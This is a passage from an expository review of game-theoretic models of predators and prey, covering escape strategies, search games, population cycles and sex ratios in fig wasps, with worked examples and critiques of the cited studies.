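Insects, fish, frogs, lizards and mammals vary their escape direction. The variation could be a mixed strategy, but it could also come from limits on how their bodies turn or what their senses detect, or from several directions being equally good.

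### Fish that hunted robotic prey

In *Responsive robotic prey reveal how predators adapt to predictability in escape tactics*, Szopa-Comley and Ioannou (2022) tested whether unpredictable escape protects prey from a real predator. They used 28 blue acara cichlids, fish about six centimetres long that hunt guppies. A robot under the tank used magnets to move an artificial prey item. When a cichlid came within 27 centimetres, the prey fled in a straight line at about 16 centimetres a second.

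Each cichlid hunted alone in 20 trials. For half the fish, the prey always fled at the same angle to the cichlid's approach. For the others, the angle changed at random from trial to trial.

The cichlids that hunted predictable prey adjusted their speed before the prey moved, approaching faster when it was going to flee directly away than when it was going to flee at an acute angle. The cichlids that hunted unpredictable prey approached at an intermediate speed whatever the angle. In the 117 trials where the prey fled at an acute angle, cichlids accelerated harder when chasing unpredictable prey than when chasing predictable prey.

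In an analysis of 325 captures by 23 cichlids, unpredictable escape made no detectable difference to how long the fish took to catch the prey. Szopa-Comley and Ioannou concluded that the predators' adjustments had cancelled out the expected benefit to the prey. As the hawk example suggests, this may have been possible because a cichlid can correct its course during a chase, and the prey fled slowly enough to give it time. Unpredictable escape may work better against ambush predators, which usually cannot change direction once they strike. It could also tire a pursuer if the harder acceleration uses more energy over a long chase.

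The experiment tested the value of unpredictability, but it did not test whether predators and prey mix their strategies as a Nash equilibrium requires. The researchers programmed the prey to choose every angle from 45 to 315 degrees with equal probability, and the prey could not change these odds in response to the cichlids. At an equilibrium, every direction the prey used must be equally safe. Weak evidence suggested that prey fleeing directly away lasted longer. If so, real prey should have chosen that direction more often.

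### Sardines and marlin

A predictable escape can work well against a fast predator that turns poorly. For *Collective anti-predator escape manoeuvres through optimal attack and avoidance strategies* (2024), Bartashevich, Herbert-Read and colleagues used drones to film striped marlin attacking a school of about 100 sardines off Baja California. The marlin attacked 136 times in 19 minutes of video. In 67 of the 104 attacks whose direction the researchers could measure, the school formed a "fountain", in which it split in two, passed the marlin on both sides and rejoined behind it.

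In the simulation, each fish near the predator tends to flee at a fixed angle to the line directly away from it. The fish also align with their neighbours and stay close to them. If the tendency to flee is strong enough, these rules produce fountains without any fish planning the split.

The marlin attacked most often from the side. The school regained its formation sooner after these attacks than after attacks from the front or back, so the marlin were not simply choosing the direction that disrupted the school longest.

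The simulated predator swims straight through the school. Real marlin often turned, so the researchers excluded 16 of the 30 measurable fountains from their detailed comparison. A fixed escape angle may work less well against a predator that turns to follow. So although the simulation gives a good account of how fountains form, it does not establish that the sardines and marlin were at a Nash equilibrium.

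### Hard to find or hard to catch

Prey can also avoid a chase by staying hidden. *Survival of an evasive prey* (2009) models predators that wander at random over a grid, and notes that prey unable to see them do best to stay still. Always hiding in the same place is riskier against a predator that searches deliberately.

Shmuel Gal and Jérôme Casas combined the search and the chase in one game in *Succession of hide-seek and pursuit-evasion at heterogeneous locations* (2014). The prey chooses a hiding place, and the predator has time to inspect k places. If it looks in the right one, it catches the prey with probability pᵢ, which depends on how hard it is to escape from place i. Let

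λ = 1/(sum of 1/pᵢ over all the places).

Suppose a predator can inspect k hiding places, and catches prey it finds in place i with probability pᵢ. The prey should hide in place i with probability λ/pᵢ, where λ is chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. Every place is then equally worth inspecting, and the predator succeeds with probability kλ. If kλ is greater than the capture probability at the safest place, the prey should always hide there instead.

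Suppose a seal has four breathing holes in the ice. A polar bear that finds the seal at the safest hole catches it a quarter of the time, and at any other hole half the time. In this example λ is 0.1.

| Holes the bear can inspect | Where the seal should be | Bear's chance of a catch |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | best hole 40%, others 20% each | 10% |
| **2** | best hole 40%, others 20% each | 20% |
| **3 or 4** | always the best hole | 25% |

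When the bear can inspect only one or two holes, the seal benefits from being hard to find. When the bear can inspect more, it will probably find the seal anyway, so the seal should choose the hole where it is hardest to catch.

In *A Normal Form Game Model of Search and Pursuit*, Alpern and Lee (2018) let places differ in how long they take to search. In one example, the prey spends 13 per cent of its time in the place where it is easiest to catch, because searching that place takes all the predator's time. The prey never uses a second place, where capture is half as likely, because the predator has time to search both it and a third, safer place.

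The original game ends after one pursuit. *Prey Should Hide More Randomly When Predator Attacks More Persistently* (Gal, Alpern and Casas, 2015) adds a fixed probability that the predator searches again after the prey escapes. Suppose the bear can inspect three holes. If it gives up after one failed pursuit, the seal should always use the best hole. If it is more than 50 per cent likely to try again, the seal should choose among the holes at random, because the bear will find it every time if it always returns to the best one. At 80 per cent, the bear would eventually succeed in 62.5 per cent of hunts if the seal always used the best hole, but in only about 49 per cent if the seal used that hole 30 per cent of the time and split the rest evenly among the others.

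Gal and colleagues wrote that their results agree with how animals behave, but they found fewer than a dozen studies of prey under repeated attack, and in most of those they described, people played the predator. Their most detailed example is a caterpillar that lives and feeds inside a leaf, leaving translucent spots on it, sometimes more than a hundred. A parasitic wasp stabs through the spots to lay its eggs in the caterpillar. In their account, a caterpillar that escapes is equally likely to move to any of the spots, which is the best strategy if all the spots are equally easy to escape from.

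Moving to a new hiding place can be dangerous. Alpern, Gal, Lee and Casas included this risk in *A stochastic game model of searching predators and hiding prey* (2019) and found that in some cases raising it makes prey move more often. A simplified example shows how this can happen. After an escape, the prey either stays in its old place or moves to a new one. The predator searches one of the two places and, if it finds the prey, catches it half the time.

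- **If moving is safe**, the prey should move half the time, and the predator succeeds 25 per cent of the time.
- **If a fifth of the prey that move die on the way**, fewer reach the new place, so the predator has less reason to search there. The prey should now move 56 per cent of the time to keep both places equally attractive. The predator catches 33 per cent of them, including those that die on the way.

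If the prey reacted to the danger by moving less often, the predator would do better to search the old place every time. In the 2019 model, prey also benefit when the players have to learn how likely capture is in each place.

A predator can also stop searching and wait in ambush for the prey to move. In *Ambush frequency should increase over time during optimal predator search for prey*, Alpern, Fokkink and colleagues (2011) modelled predators that switch between the two methods. The possibility of an ambush discourages prey from moving, and prey that stay put are easier to find by systematic searching. A predator may therefore alternate between searching and ambushing even if its hunger and surroundings stay the same.

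### Wolves and sheep on a grid

In search games, modellers choose the probability of capture at each place. In *Nash equilibrium of attack and defense behaviors between predators and prey*, Ichijo, Kawamura and Nakamura (2025) instead calculated capture probabilities from how simulated animals move. The study used no data from real animals.

In the model, a "wolf" starts at the centre of a 5 × 5 grid and a "sheep" starts on another square. Each normally moves one square per step in a random direction. When it detects the other, it can stop, keep its speed, or move two squares. Stopping counts as ambush for the wolf and freezing for the sheep, while speeding up counts as chasing or fleeing. Each animal's detection distance is 0, 1 or 2 squares, and the wolf eats the sheep if they land on the same square.

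The researchers calculated p, the proportion of cases that ended in capture, across every starting position and direction of movement for a single step. The wolf's payoff is p and the sheep's is 1 − p, so the game is constant-sum. They repeated this for each combination of speeds to build a payoff table for every pair of detection distances, then computed the equilibria from these tables. Four of the nine pairs show the main patterns.

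| Wolf detects at | Sheep detects at | Wolf's strategy | Sheep's strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | **0** | ambush | none, as it never detects the wolf |
| **1** | **1** | no change | flee |
| **1** | **2** | no preference | freeze |
| **2** | **2** | mixed | mixed |

In the last case, the wolf and the sheep each speed up with probability 0.363, keep their speed with probability 0.499 and stop with probability 0.139. The probabilities are the same for both because neither knows which direction the other is in, so chasing and fleeing are the same movement, a faster step in a random direction. A fleeing sheep may therefore run into the wolf.

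The direction in which prey flee makes a large difference to real escapes. In *Optimal locomotor strategy for predator avoidance in fish prey*, a simulation of fish, predators caught prey almost instantly if the prey did not try to swim away from them. The faster the prey turned away, the less likely a predator was to strike.

The sheep's choice to freeze at distance 2 depends on the length of the encounter, which the calculation limits to one step. A wolf that detects nothing beyond one square keeps moving one square per step, so it cannot reach a sheep that stays two squares away within that step. It might reach the sheep on the next one.

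Ichijo and colleagues thought freezing at that range was unrealistic. They repeated the calculation with the animals starting next to each other, which they treated as equivalent to allowing a second step. When the sheep could detect the wolf from farther away than the wolf could detect it, the sheep's equilibrium strategy then changed from freezing to fleeing. Both are equilibrium strategies in their respective games, which differ only in how much of the encounter the modellers included.

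Both versions also leave out a common reason for freezing, which is that a predator is less likely to notice prey that stays still. In the simulation, detection depends only on distance.

### From one pair to a population

The researchers then simulated whole populations. Wolves ate sheep, sheep ate grass, and both used energy, reproduced and died. An animal that detected an opponent could change its speed to any of 11 values between zero and double. For each combination of behaviours, the researchers ran the simulation for 10,000 steps and averaged the payoffs over the next 1,000. A wolf's payoff was the number of captures per wolf in each step, and a sheep's was its chance of surviving the step without meeting a wolf.

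When both species detected each other at distance 2, the equilibrium was mixed:

- wolves chase with probability 0.462 and ambush with probability 0.538
- sheep flee with probability 0.605 and freeze with probability 0.395

If the animals choose independently, about 21 per cent of their encounters pair a waiting wolf with a frozen sheep.

These probabilities apply to one setting of the animals' energy use and the wolves' reproduction rate. Ichijo and colleagues tried 12 settings with the same detection distances. Both species mixed strategies in six, only the sheep did in one, and neither did in the other five. In the setting that produced these probabilities, the wolves died out in 7 of the 16 combinations of detection distances, so the researchers could not determine a best strategy in those cases.

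Another problem is that the researchers calculated these equilibria from runs in which all the wolves behaved alike, as did all the sheep. The payoffs therefore measure what happens when a whole species changes its behaviour at once, whereas an equilibrium among individuals depends on what one animal would gain by changing alone. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test whether a rare mutant could invade, so the equilibria may not be evolutionarily stable.

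They wrote that previous studies had not determined the Nash equilibrium for such encounters, but Gal and colleagues had already derived exact equilibria for search and pursuit. The simulation adds a way to obtain payoffs from rules of movement and detection.

Ichijo and colleagues also suggest that predators learn how to attack, while prey mostly inherit their defences because they cannot learn from a fatal mistake. The simulation did not include learning by either side. Mice have inborn circuits for fleeing and freezing, but prey can also learn from attacks they survive, as the goldfish that had met an egret did.

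### Is it a positive-sum game?

In most of the population simulations, the wolf's and sheep's payoffs added up to more than 1, so Ichijo and colleagues called the games positive-sum. Let E be the number of captures in a step, W the number of wolves, and S the number of sheep before the captures. The sum of the payoffs is

E/W + (1 − E/S) = 1 + E·(1/W − 1/S).

If there are any captures, this is greater than 1 whenever sheep outnumber wolves. Suppose there are 100 wolves and 400 sheep.

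| Captures | Wolf's payoff | Sheep's payoff | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| **20** | 0.20 | 0.95 | 1.15 |
| **40** | 0.40 | 0.90 | 1.30 |

The sum cannot measure a shared interest, because it rises when the wolves eat more sheep. Each capture adds 1/100 to the average wolf's payoff and subtracts only 1/400 from the average sheep's. But payoffs in different species have no common scale, so we could just as well multiply the sheep's payoff by 4, which would make the sum 4 in both rows. As long as the numbers of wolves and sheep stay fixed, their interests in this game are strictly opposed.

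In the simulation, the numbers of wolves and sheep can change, and in one comparison both payoffs rose. When sheep could not detect wolves, increasing the wolves' detection distance left the number of captures about the same but reduced the number of wolves. Each remaining wolf caught more, and each sheep was safer because there were more sheep. Ichijo and colleagues concluded that prey may benefit indirectly from competition among predators.

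The wolves probably did not benefit. In a steady population, each wolf catches on average just enough to cover the energy it uses and to replace itself. If detecting and chasing sheep from farther away uses more energy, each wolf must catch more to maintain the population, so the same supply of sheep supports fewer wolves. Their payoff in the simulation then rises, but their fitness, measured by the population's growth rate, is still zero.

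## Do predator and prey populations settle at an equilibrium?

Ecologists usually use "equilibrium" to mean that population sizes stay constant. In a constant wolf population, births balance deaths, so the average growth rate per wolf is zero whether wolves hunt well or badly. A Nash equilibrium instead requires that no individual could do better by changing its own behavior, which can be true while populations grow or shrink. Predators and prey can reach either kind of equilibrium without the other, or cycle around both.

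### Cycles without choices

Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra each published the standard model of predator and prey numbers in the 1920s. For n prey and p predators, their equations are

dn/dt = n·(r − a·p)

dp/dt = p·(b·n − m)

Without predators, the prey population grows at rate r, and each predator lowers that rate by a. Without prey, the predator population declines at rate m, and each prey animal raises its growth rate by b. Both populations stay constant when the number of predators, p, is r/a and the number of prey, n, is m/b. If r is 0.5 per year, a is 0.01, m is 0.2 and b is 0.00001, this happens at 50 predators and 20,000 prey.

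Any other starting point with both species present leads to a cycle. Suppose there are 20,000 prey but only 25 predators. The prey multiply, the predators increase on the extra food, the prey decline, and then the predators starve. Prey numbers swing between about 6,200 and 46,600, and predator numbers between 25 and 88. The same cycle repeats forever because the quantity

b·n − m·ln n + a·p − r·ln p

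never changes. Over a full cycle, the averages are still 20,000 prey and 50 predators.

In the Lotka-Volterra equations, doubling the prey's growth rate would double the equilibrium number of predators and leave the number of prey unchanged. Similarly, in the two-patch game, better food for the prey drew in predators but did not change the prey's distribution. But the animals in that game chose where to go, whereas the Lotka-Volterra equations assume that all predators hunt alike and all prey are equally easy to catch, so there are no strategies to which a Nash equilibrium could apply.

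The cycles are also easily disrupted, and Salter (2026), in teaching modules written with Wayne Getz, uses them to show how small changes in a model can alter its behaviour. The simplest way of solving the equations on a computer, which advances them in short straight steps, introduces errors that make the cycles grow ever wider. If the habitat can support only a limited number of prey, the cycles shrink until both populations are constant.

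Handling time, the time a predator needs to subdue and eat each prey animal, has the opposite effect. Suppose it is about nine hours in the example above. The populations then settle at an equilibrium if the habitat could support up to 150,000 prey without predators, and cycle permanently if it could support more. Ecologists call this the paradox of enrichment because a richer habitat makes the populations less stable.

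### A steady population that mutants can invade

Suppose the 20,000 prey and 50 predators are holding steady when a more watchful type of prey appears. It feeds less, so its growth rate without predators is 0.45 instead of 0.5, but each predator lowers that rate by only 0.008 instead of 0.01. With 50 predators, the ordinary prey grow at 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and the watchful type at 0.45 − 0.4 = 0.05, so the watchful type spreads. The population sizes were constant, but the prey were not at a Nash equilibrium, because an individual could do better by being more watchful.

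Once the watchful type has taken over, the populations stay constant at about 56 predators and 25,000 prey. The original type would decline by about 6 per cent a year, so it cannot return. In this model, selection favours the prey type with the highest r/a, which is the number of predators it can withstand without declining.

This result also holds when the populations cycle. The ordinary prey keep the average number of predators at 50 over a full cycle, so the watchful type still grows at an average rate of 0.05. *Evolutionarily stable strategies in stable and periodically fluctuating populations*, by Grunert, Holden and colleagues, shows more generally that, in a model with handling time and a limit on prey numbers, an ESS lies at a local optimum of a certain function of the model's parameters. This function has a similar form whether the populations settle or cycle. The result is purely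 mathematical, but it means biologists can look for an ESS in a population whose numbers never settle.

### The two-patch game in motion

Strategies can cycle too, even if numbers are constant. In the two-patch game, let x be the share of prey in patch A and y the share of predators there. The payoffs in the original example make A better than B by 12 − 20y for prey and by 2x − 1 for predators. If each species follows the replicator equation, then

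x′ = x·(1 − x)·(12 − 20y)

y′ = k·y·(1 − y)·(2x − 1)

where x′ and y′ are the rates of change and k is how quickly predators respond to a difference in payoff. The Nash equilibrium is x = 0.5 and y = 0.6.

Hofbauer (1996), in *Evolutionary dynamics for bimatrix games*, analysed equations of this form, which also describe a well-known model of courtship between faithful or philandering males and fast or coy females. As in the Lotka-Volterra model, there is a quantity that never changes. Here it is

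k·ln[x·(1 − x)] + 12·ln y + 8·ln(1 − y).

This holds because the terms' rates of change always cancel. The first term changes at the rate k·(1 − 2x)·(12 − 20y). The other two together change at the rate (12/y − 8/(1 − y))·y′, which simplifies to k·(2x − 1)·(12 − 20y).

The quantity is highest only at the Nash equilibrium, so a population that starts away from the equilibrium can never reach it. The table shows four moments in the cycle that follows when k is 1, the prey start evenly split, and 70 per cent of the predators start in A.

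| Prey in A | Predators in A | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 70% | prey leave A |
| **20%** | 60% | predators leave A |
| **50%** | 49% | prey return to A |
| **80%** | 60% | predators return to A |

Faster predators make the prey's swings smaller. If k were 4, the share of prey in A would range only from 34 to 66 per cent.

As in rock-paper-scissors, the averages over a full cycle still equal the Nash equilibrium values. The ratio of prey in A to prey in B grows at the rate 12 − 20y, which must average zero over the cycle, so y averages 0.6. By the same argument, x averages 0.5. The average payoffs also match the equilibrium payoffs, at −3 for the prey and 1/2 for the predators.

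At almost every moment, however, some animals could have done better in the other patch. A biologist who visited once could find anywhere from 20 to 80 per cent of the prey in patch A.

The averages match the equilibrium only if the payoffs change linearly with the shares, as they do here, and no strategy comes ever closer to dying out. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, give the corresponding theorem for a single population. If every strategy stays above some minimum share in the long run, the averages converge to the one rest point at which all strategies are present. If the population instead spirals outwards, as in some versions of rock-paper-scissors, it spends longer and longer near each extreme, and the averages may never settle.

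### Why a mix of strategies is hard to stabilize

Reinhard Selten proved in 1980 that a game between players in distinct roles, such as predator and prey, has no mixed ESS. The mix of Hawks and Doves is stable because Hawks also meet other Hawks, but prey in the two-patch game do not play against other prey. As long as 60 per cent of the predators are in A, mutant prey that always feed in A get −3, the same as all other prey, however common the mutants become.

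Such a mutant can spread by drift, so the mix fails the stability condition. Only a response by the predators can check its spread, and that response sets off the cycle. An ESS in a game of this kind must be a strict equilibrium in pure strategies, such as Bourgeois when both contestants can see who owns the resource.

Hofbauer describes the counterpart of Selten's theorem for changing populations. With a suitable measure of volume, the replicator equation for two populations preserves the volume of a group of nearby starting points as the populations change. The group may stretch and bend, but it cannot shrink to a single point where every strategy is present.

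When each species has three or more options, populations may not stay on closed cycles. Hofbauer found that they typically drift away from a mixed equilibrium, at first so slowly that "one has to be patient" to see it in a simulation. Mathematicians had proved that populations stay near the equilibrium in only one case, when the payoffs can be rescaled to make the game zero-sum.

A population that keeps cycling can still resist mutants in a weaker sense. In *Oscillatory evolutionarily stable state and limit cycle in replicator dynamics*, Chakraborty, Dubey and colleagues (2026) define an evolutionarily stable cycle as one on which mutants have a lower average payoff than residents over the whole cycle, and prove that such a cycle attracts nearby populations. Their theory covers a single population with at least four strategies. The cycles of the two-patch game would not qualify as evolutionarily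 stable, because a small disturbance moves the animals permanently onto a different cycle.

### What makes the cycles shrink or grow

Selten's theorem assumes that an animal's payoff depends only on what the other species does. Small departures from this assumption determine whether the cycles last.

- **Predators that interfere with one another.** If a predator's payoff falls by half the share of predators in its patch, as in the earlier example of interference, and k = 1, a small cycle shrinks by about two-fifths each time round. The animals settle at the Nash equilibrium.
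- **Prey that are safer in company.** Suppose instead that a prey animal's payoff rises by 0.4 times the share of prey in its patch. Prey now tend to stay where other prey are, so they leave a dangerous patch too late. A small cycle grows by about half each time round.

The outcome also depends on how strategies spread. Maynard Smith proposed a version of the replicator equation that divides each payoff difference by the species' average payoff plus a constant for background fitness. Hofbauer notes that in constant-sum games this change alone brings the populations to the Nash equilibrium, while other ways of adjusting the speed drive them away from it. If generations are separate and both species change at the same moment, the cycles grow, as in rock-paper-scissors. In Hofbauer's simulations of a game with two strategies per species, the cycles stayed the same size when the species took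 turns changing.

No general theorem can therefore determine whether real predators and prey will settle at a mixed equilibrium, because the outcome depends on how much members of the same species affect one another and on whether strategies spread by inheritance, learning or some other process. The Nash equilibrium in the two-patch game is the same however strategies spread.

### When behaviour and numbers change together

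The models so far have held either population sizes or strategies fixed. In *Evolution of Mobility in Predator-Prey Systems*, Xu, Cressman and Křivan (2014) let both change. Each predator either moves in search of prey or waits in ambush, and each prey animal either moves or stays still. The table shows how efficiently a predator catches prey in one of their examples.

| | Prey move | Prey stay still |
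|---|---|---|
| **Predator moves** | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| **Predator waits** | 1.3 | 0.2 |

Moving predators are good at finding still prey, and waiting predators are good at catching prey that come past. At the Nash equilibrium, 54 per cent of the prey and 46 per cent of the predators move. If population sizes are fixed, the shares that move circle this point forever under the replicator equation, as in the two-patch game. Xu and colleagues also tried a rule under which animals switch more readily to the currently better strategy, and the shares then spiralled in to the equilibrium.

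They next added births and deaths, using the Lotka-Volterra equations with a limit on prey numbers. In their simulations, the population numbers and the strategies both settled, even under the replicator equation, though sometimes very slowly. This can be slow because at the Nash equilibrium neither species can change the overall catch by shifting its own behaviour alone. Small cycles in behaviour therefore barely affect the numbers, and the limit on prey, which steadies the numbers, does little to steady the behaviour. Xu and colleagues warn that in a real population chance events would keep the animals from reaching the exact equilibrium, and could eliminate a strategy or a species.

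Handling time changes the outcome because a predator busy with one prey animal cannot attack another. Prey are therefore safer when many others behave the same way, and this kind of effect makes cycles grow. Xu and colleagues simplified the game so that moving predators catch only still prey and waiting predators catch only moving prey. In this version, the mixed equilibrium was unstable for every handling time at which it existed. The table summarizes their simulations, with handling time in the model's own units.

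| Handling time | Replicator equation | Faster switching |
|---|---|---|
| **under 0.14** | regular cycles | regular cycles |
| **0.14 to 0.86** | complicated cycles, some apparently chaotic | regular cycles |
| **0.86 to 1.41** | regular cycles with very large swings | regular cycles |
| **1.41 to 3.09** | predators die out | both species survive |
| **over 3.09** | predators die out | predators die out |

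In the fourth row, the predators' survival depends on how fast they can change their behaviour, so it cannot be predicted from the payoffs and the Nash equilibrium alone. Under the replicator equation, nearly all the prey end up moving, and the predators die out before enough of them are waiting in ambush.

The model can also have an equilibrium in pure strategies. If animals wander at random, a predator meets more prey by moving, whatever the prey do, and prey meet fewer predators by staying still. Without handling time, all the simulated predators end up moving and all the prey end up still, if there is enough food to keep the predators alive. With a long enough handling time, the prey may all stay still or all move, depending on how they started, because each is safest doing what most of the others do.

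Xu and colleagues chose their numbers to illustrate the possibilities and did not estimate them from real species. Their results are a reason to measure handling times and learning rates as well as payoffs, since all three can affect whether the animals ever settle.

### The link between Lotka-Volterra and replicator equations

The cycles in numbers resemble the cycles in strategies because the same mathematics describes both. Josef Hofbauer proved in 1981 that any replicator equation with n strategies has the same paths as a Lotka-Volterra model with n − 1 species. The proof uses one strategy as a reference and divides the share of every other strategy by the reference strategy's share. These ratios behave like the population sizes of the n − 1 species.

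For example, take a game with the following payoffs to the strategy on the left.

| | Against "prey" | Against "predator" | Against reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **"Prey"** | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **"Predator"** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Reference** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Let n be the ratio of the "prey" share to the reference share, p the ratio of the "predator" share to it, and z the reference share itself. The replicator equation gives

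dn/dt = z·n·(1 − p)

dp/dt = z·p·(n − 1)

These are the Lotka-Volterra equations with every constant equal to 1, except for an added factor z, which changes only the speed at which the populations follow the same paths. The constant populations n = 1 and p = 1 correspond to a Nash equilibrium with one third of each strategy.

In this game, being a predator is a strategy, as if an animal could turn from a hare into a lynx. The equivalence lets mathematicians apply results from one field to the other, but it does not mean that when lynx and hare numbers are constant, each animal is behaving as well as it could.

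Çelik, Isoldi and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Coexistence in Ecologies and Games*, use the equivalence to study "impossible ecologies", combinations of species that can never coexist stably under Lotka-Volterra equations, however strong or weak their effects on one another. An example is two species that each need the other to survive and benefit in proportion to its numbers. If both fall slightly below an equilibrium, both keep declining. This is the only impossible combination of two species, so a predator and its prey can always coexist stably for some strengths of interaction.

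Earlier researchers suspected that 11 four-species combinations were impossible, and Çelik and colleagues proved that all 11 are. Each corresponds to a class of games in which no ESS uses every strategy. The combinations are no longer ruled out if the effect of one species on another can depend on a third, as when a plant gives prey somewhere to hide. Their work is purely mathematical, and how often such three-way effects allow coexistence in nature remains an open question.

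### Algae that evolved during the cycle

In 2003 Takehito Yoshida and colleagues tested whether evolution can change a real predator-prey cycle. They grew single-celled algae in laboratory cultures with rotifers, microscopic animals that eat them. Some cultures began with a single clone of algae, so the prey had no genetic differences for selection to act on, while others contained several clones. The researchers confirmed that algae better defended against rotifers competed less well with other algae.

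With a single algal clone, the cycles were short, and the rotifers peaked about a quarter of a cycle after the algae, as in the Lotka-Volterra model. With several clones, the cycles were long, and algae were abundant when rotifers were scarce and vice versa. A model that allowed the prey to evolve had predicted both patterns.

The trade-off between defence and competitive ability explains the difference. When rotifers are common, selection favours defended algae. The algae can then recover while the rotifers, which have little they can eat efficiently, become scarce. Once rotifers are rare, defence brings little benefit, and algae that compete better but are easier to eat take over. The rotifers then increase again.

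Evolution can also hide a predator-prey cycle. In *Cryptic Population Dynamics*, Yoshida, Ellner and colleagues (2007) reported that the number of predators swung widely while the total number of prey hardly changed, both in cultures of rotifers and algae and in cultures of bacteria and the viruses that infect them. Suppose a culture always contains 100 units of algae, but the edible share varies between 20 and 80 per cent. The rotifers' food supply then varies fourfold, but someone who counted only algae would see a steady population and might conclude that rotifers had no effect on it.

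The 2003 experiment is strong evidence that strategies and numbers can change on the same timescale, because the researchers altered the prey's ability to evolve and the cycles changed as predicted. It does not show that the algae were at a Nash equilibrium. The defended type's success depended on the number of rotifers, and the best strategy kept changing as that number did.

Cruz and Neves (2026) analyse a general model of this situation in *Predator-dependent replicator dynamics or a predator-prey model with two prey types*. The peacock, whose bright tail attracts both mates and predators, inspired the model. Suppose bright birds grow at a rate of 3 and dull ones at a rate of 2, and each unit of predators lowers these rates by 2 and 1 respectively. Bright birds spread when there is less than one unit of predators and dull birds spread when there is more, so the number of predators determines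 which game the prey play against one another.

In the full model, each prey type's breeding success and risk of capture can also depend on how common that type is. This gives 16 combinations of conditions, and Cruz and Neves found that both prey types and the predator can coexist in 14 of them. In the other two, one prey type always breeds faster and is harder to catch, so it replaces the other. When coexistence is possible, the three populations may hold steady or cycle permanently. Cruz and Neves illustrate these outcomes with numerical examples and do not use data from peacocks or any other animal.

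### Sleeping hours, and kiwi and stoats

*From daylight to darkness*, which models when predators and prey should be active, shows a difficulty in combining games with population models. In one example, the Nash equilibrium has 22 per cent of the prey active by day and 78 per cent around dusk, while 83 per cent of the predators are active by day and 17 per cent by night. Under the replicator equation, the shares cycle around these values.

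Each species' payoff in this model is its average population over two simulated days, assuming all its members follow the same schedule. As in the simulation of wolves and sheep, the payoffs measure how well a schedule works for the whole species, so selection among individuals would not necessarily favour the equilibrium. The results come entirely from simulations with chosen values, so they do not predict the schedule of any particular species.

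Sanatkumar (2026), working with Sierra Sharma, modeled kiwi, the flightless birds of New Zealand, and stoats, a predator that people there remove to protect the kiwi. The model combines a Lotka-Volterra system with a replicator equation for the share of kiwi that feed in the open, and it takes its parameters from published field data. The outcome depends on how fast people remove stoats.

| Removal rate | Kiwi | Stoats |
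|---|---|---|
| **below 0.165** | cannot recover | persist |
| **0.165 to 0.25** | recover | persist in low numbers |
| **0.25 to 0.33** | recover | persist by eating the additional kiwi |
| **above 0.33** | recover | die out |

At equilibrium, about 44 per cent of kiwi feed in the open with no stoat control, rising to about 76 per cent with full control. This change in behaviour speeds up the kiwi's recovery. A model that tracked only population sizes would leave out this effect and could give the wrong recovery rate.

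The thresholds are much less certain than they appear in the table. Across the range of values in the literature, the lowest threshold varies from 0.07 to 0.33 and the highest from 0.21 to 0.51, although Sanatkumar calls them robust. A removal rate of 0.30 could therefore be too low for kiwi to recover at all, or high enough to eliminate the stoats. Most of the uncertainty comes from the stoats' birth and death rates, so better estimates of those would make the model more useful to conservationists.

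The field data supply the model's parameters but do not test its predictions. The predicted change in feeding behaviour would be a good one to test, because conservationists could record how often kiwi feed in the open before and after removing stoats, and compare the result with areas where stoats remain.

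## How is a game model of a natural system tested against data?

To test a model such as the one of kiwi and stoats, biologists have to compare what it predicts with observations they did not use to build it. For a game model, a full test has five steps:

1. List the strategies the organisms could use.
2. Measure the payoffs without relying on the behaviour that the model should explain.
3. Calculate the equilibrium.
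4. Compare it with what the organisms do.
5. Disturb the population and see whether it returns.

The Hawk-Dove game shows why payoffs need to be measured independently of the behaviour the model predicts. The model predicts that the share of Hawks will be V/C, where V is the value of winning and C is the harm from injury. A biologist who finds 30 per cent Hawks can make the model fit by assuming that V is 3 and C is 10, and could fit any other share in the same way. If the biologist instead estimates V and C from the number of offspring that winners and injured animals go on to raise, the model can turn out to be wrong.

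The last step checks whether the data match the prediction only by coincidence. If the population is at the equilibrium, removing most of the Hawks should raise the remaining Hawks' payoff above the Doves', and Hawks should become more common again. Their payoff need not change if something else keeps Hawks at 30 per cent.

Few studies complete all five steps. The kinds of evidence they offer, from weakest to strongest, are roughly these:

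| Evidence | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|
| **An effect goes in the predicted direction** | many other theories may predict the same direction |
| **The strategies in use have equal payoffs** | the choice may not matter, or the data may be too few to reveal a difference |
| **A measurement matches a predicted number** | a simpler rule may give a similar number |
| **Rare alternatives fail to invade, and the population returns after a disturbance** | an alternative that nobody tried might succeed |

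The order is only a guide, because an effect in the same direction across 25 species can be better evidence than one matching number, such as the average waiting times of the egrets and goldfish.

### Sex ratios when brothers compete for mates

Greeff and Kjellberg (2022) argue in *Pollinating fig wasps' simple solutions to complex sex ratio problems* that, at least for fig wasps, biologists have exaggerated the match between theory and observed sex ratios, which many regard as a triumph. The theory goes back to Hamilton's 1967 paper on "unbeatable" sex ratios. In many small wasps, a few mothers lay their eggs in one place, the offspring mate there, and only the daughters leave. A mother gains little from having many sons because they mostly compete with one another for the same females, which biologists call local mate competition.

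Suppose that n mothers lay equal numbers of eggs in one place. One mother makes a fraction x of her eggs sons, and each of the others makes a fraction z sons. Measured in clutches, the place then produces

- S = x + (n − 1)·z sons
- D = (1 − x) + (n − 1)·(1 − z) daughters

Each son mates with D/S females on average. The first mother's payoff is the number of families that her daughters and her sons' mates will start:

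W = (1 − x) + x·D/S.

If she replaces a daughter with a son, she loses one family and gains D/S. Her other sons also lose some matings, because there is one female fewer and one rival more. At equilibrium the gains and losses cancel:

−1 + D/S − x/S − x·D/S² = 0.

When all the mothers use the same ratio, S is n·x and D is n·(1 − x). Substituting these and multiplying by x gives 1 − 2x − 1/n = 0, so

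x = (n − 1)/(2n).

The predicted share of sons is zero for a single mother, which in practice means she produces just enough sons to mate with all her daughters. The share rises to 0.25 for two mothers and 0.375 for four, and it approaches one half as the number of mothers grows.

A numerical check confirms the result for two mothers. If each lays 20 eggs, 5 of them sons, there are three females for every male, and each mother's payoff is 15 + 5·3 = 30. If one switches to 10 sons, her payoff falls to 26.7, and if she switches to 2, it falls to 27.4.

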